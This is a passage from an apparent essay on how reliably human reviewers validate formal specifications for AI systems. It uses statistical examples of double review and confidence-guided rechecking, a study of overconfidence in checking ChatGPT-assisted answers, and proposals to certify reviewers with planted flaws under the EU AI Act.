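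A second review can make an approval less reliable. Suppose two reviewers each approve 720 of 900 valid specifications and the same 60 invalid ones, perhaps because they share a misconception about "until". If their mistaken rejections of valid specifications are independent, they both approve 576 of the valid ones and all 60 invalid ones. Requiring both approvals then lowers the share of approved specifications that are valid from 92.3% to 90.6%, because the second review removes only valid ones.

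Article 14 of the AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify a remote biometric identification match before a deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Working separately prevents one person from simply deferring to the other, but it doesn't make their errors independent, because they may have had the same training and the same pair of faces can mislead them both.

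### Using confidence to choose what to recheck

Confidence can make a weak reviewer much more useful, but only if it has resolution. The weak reviewer has approved 780 specifications, of which 60 are invalid. Suppose the organization can recheck only 195 of them, and that a recheck catches every flaw. If the reviewer's confidence has no resolution, using it to choose which specifications to recheck is no better than choosing at random, which would find about 15 of the 60 invalid specifications and miss the other 45.

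Suppose the reviewer marks 195 approvals as doubtful, including 40 of the 60 invalid specifications. Rechecking them catches all 40. Of the 585 approvals that nobody rechecks, about 97% are valid, which is nearly as good as the strong reviewer's record.

That example is optimistic. Its area under the curve, the measure of resolution used earlier, would be 0.73, compared with 0.62 to 0.65 for the students and doctors in Friedman and colleagues' study. In the robot game, confidence differed so little between right and wrong answers that it would hardly have helped.

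Random rechecks also show how often approvals are wrong. If 15 of 195 randomly chosen approvals are invalid, the organization can estimate that between 5% and 12% of all the reviewer's approvals are invalid. Rechecking only the doubtful approvals would not provide this estimate.

### Confidence in checking answers produced with AI

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) gave students and staff at one German institute four math problems and let them use ChatGPT. They asked those who used it whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it. A reviewer who signs off on an answer claims something close to being able to prove it correct. The study used the same problems in three waves over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants.

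The results of the third wave were:

| Problem | Thought the solution was correct | Said they could prove it | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of 150 | 100% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| Right triangle | 93.8% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Probability with two draws | 88.2% | 71.4% | 66.7% |
| Maximizing profit under constraints | 93.8% | 80.0% | 47.8% |

On the hardest problem, 80% of respondents said they could prove their solution was correct, but only 11 of 23 people answered correctly. On the other three problems, the share who said they could prove their solution was within five percentage points of the share who answered correctly. This pattern resembles the hard-easy effect, in which confidence falls by less than accuracy as problems get harder.

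The gap on the hardest problem may be smaller than it looks, because different numbers of people answered each question. The 93.8% who thought their solution was correct fits 15 out of 16 people, but no whole number out of 22 or 23. If all 11 correct answers came from those 16 people, 69% of them were right, still 25 points below the share who thought they were. The gap for proof is less certain. If the 80.0% is 16 of 20 people, at least five overestimated themselves, but it could also be 12 of 15, and then perhaps only one did.

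*On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the third wave, reported a gap of up to 80.8 percentage points between belief and accuracy. That figure is right only if 13.0% of people solved the hardest problem. One table in the 2026 paper still lists 13.0%, but the paper's count of correct answers gives 47.8%, which makes the gap 46 points.

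The study by Hümmer and colleagues had no comparison group without AI, so it can't show that ChatGPT made people overconfident. It also didn't test whether participants could find an error in a solution, which they acknowledge. None of the problems involved a formal specification, and the participants were not selected for expertise in verification. The results are a reason to test people who say they can verify AI output, but don't show how a formal methods expert would perform.

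### The case for relying on experts

Experts are probably more accurate than other reviewers, and even a modest advantage is useful. Suppose expertise lowers the weak reviewer's approval rate for invalid specifications from 60% to 40% and changes nothing else. An expert's approval then raises the probability that a specification is valid to almost 95%, slightly more than two independent approvals from weak reviewers would. The experiments on temporal logic and Z suggest that training can improve how well people read and write formulas, but it is unknown whether it improves validation this much.

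Most of those experiments also had people read formulas unaided. An expert at work can use a model checker to search for behavior that satisfies the specification but breaks another rule. Someone without training would struggle to do this, because it requires writing the other rule correctly and understanding the result. The experiments may therefore underestimate experts who have good tools and enough time to use them.

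With such tools, an expert can also provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's confidence. If an expert rejects the grid-game specification and shows the losing path, anyone can replay it and watch the robot lose, whether or not the expert is well calibrated. Approvals rarely come with evidence this strong, because the expert would need an argument covering every permitted path. An organization could at least ask reviewers what they checked, what they assumed and which kinds of failure they searched for.

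Sign-off also makes someone accountable. A named reviewer has a reason to be careful and, with enough authority, can stop a release. After an accident, investigators know whom to ask. These are good reasons to require a signature even if it is weak evidence that the specification is valid. But accountability doesn't give reviewers skills or time they lack, and if an organization ignores this, sign-off may mainly serve to assign blame.

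The strongest argument for human approval is that there is no better way to judge intent. The AI judges described earlier did well at comparing formal specifications with written requirements, but someone still has to decide whether the requirements describe what people want. A traffic engineer or a cyclist probably knows more than a logician about how much room a vehicle should leave a bicycle. The logician could work out and sign off on what the specification permits, then show them examples, including unpleasant ones, so that they could sign off on whether the behavior is acceptable.

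### Requiring a record of errors

The organization can still record each reviewer's errors using planted flaws, as described earlier. It would also have to include specifications known to be valid, so that a reviewer who rejects everything doesn't look skilled. It would then know how often each reviewer approves flawed specifications and how often they approve valid ones.

A rough record of a reviewer's performance doesn't require many cases. Suppose an organization gives each reviewer 12 flawed specifications and passes anyone who approves no more than four. It would correctly pass the strong reviewer about 93% of the time and fail the weak one about 94% of the time. Confirming that a reviewer meets a high standard takes more cases. For the organization to be 95% confident that a reviewer approves fewer than 5% of flawed specifications, the reviewer would need to catch 59 out of 59.

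There are reasonable objections to such a requirement. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, and a reviewer's record with delivery robots may not predict how well they judge a new kind of AI system. Reviewers who know they are being scored may reject more good specifications to be safe. Few people can write realistic flawed specifications, and they may be the same experts that organizations need as reviewers. For a small team, writing 12 good test cases might cost more than the review.

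But if a reviewer's score on delivery robots is a poor predictor of how they will do on a new system, their degree and years of experience are probably even worse predictors. The effort of testing reviewers is easier to justify when many people rely on a few of them, because an organization can use the same test cases for every reviewer, provided it keeps the answers secret.

Regulators could require such records without inventing a new kind of assessment. The Department of Defense suggests certifying an autonomous system only for tasks on which it has proved trustworthy, and compares this to how human operators earn certifications as they train. An organization could certify specification reviewers in the same way, perhaps starting with safety rules about movement and later adding rules that involve interactions with people.

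The European Commission has to write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and it could use them to specify what counts as evidence of competence. Once Article 26 applies, deployers will have to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. The logs might show how often overseers overrode the system, but deployers would need cases with known answers to find out whether the overseers were right.
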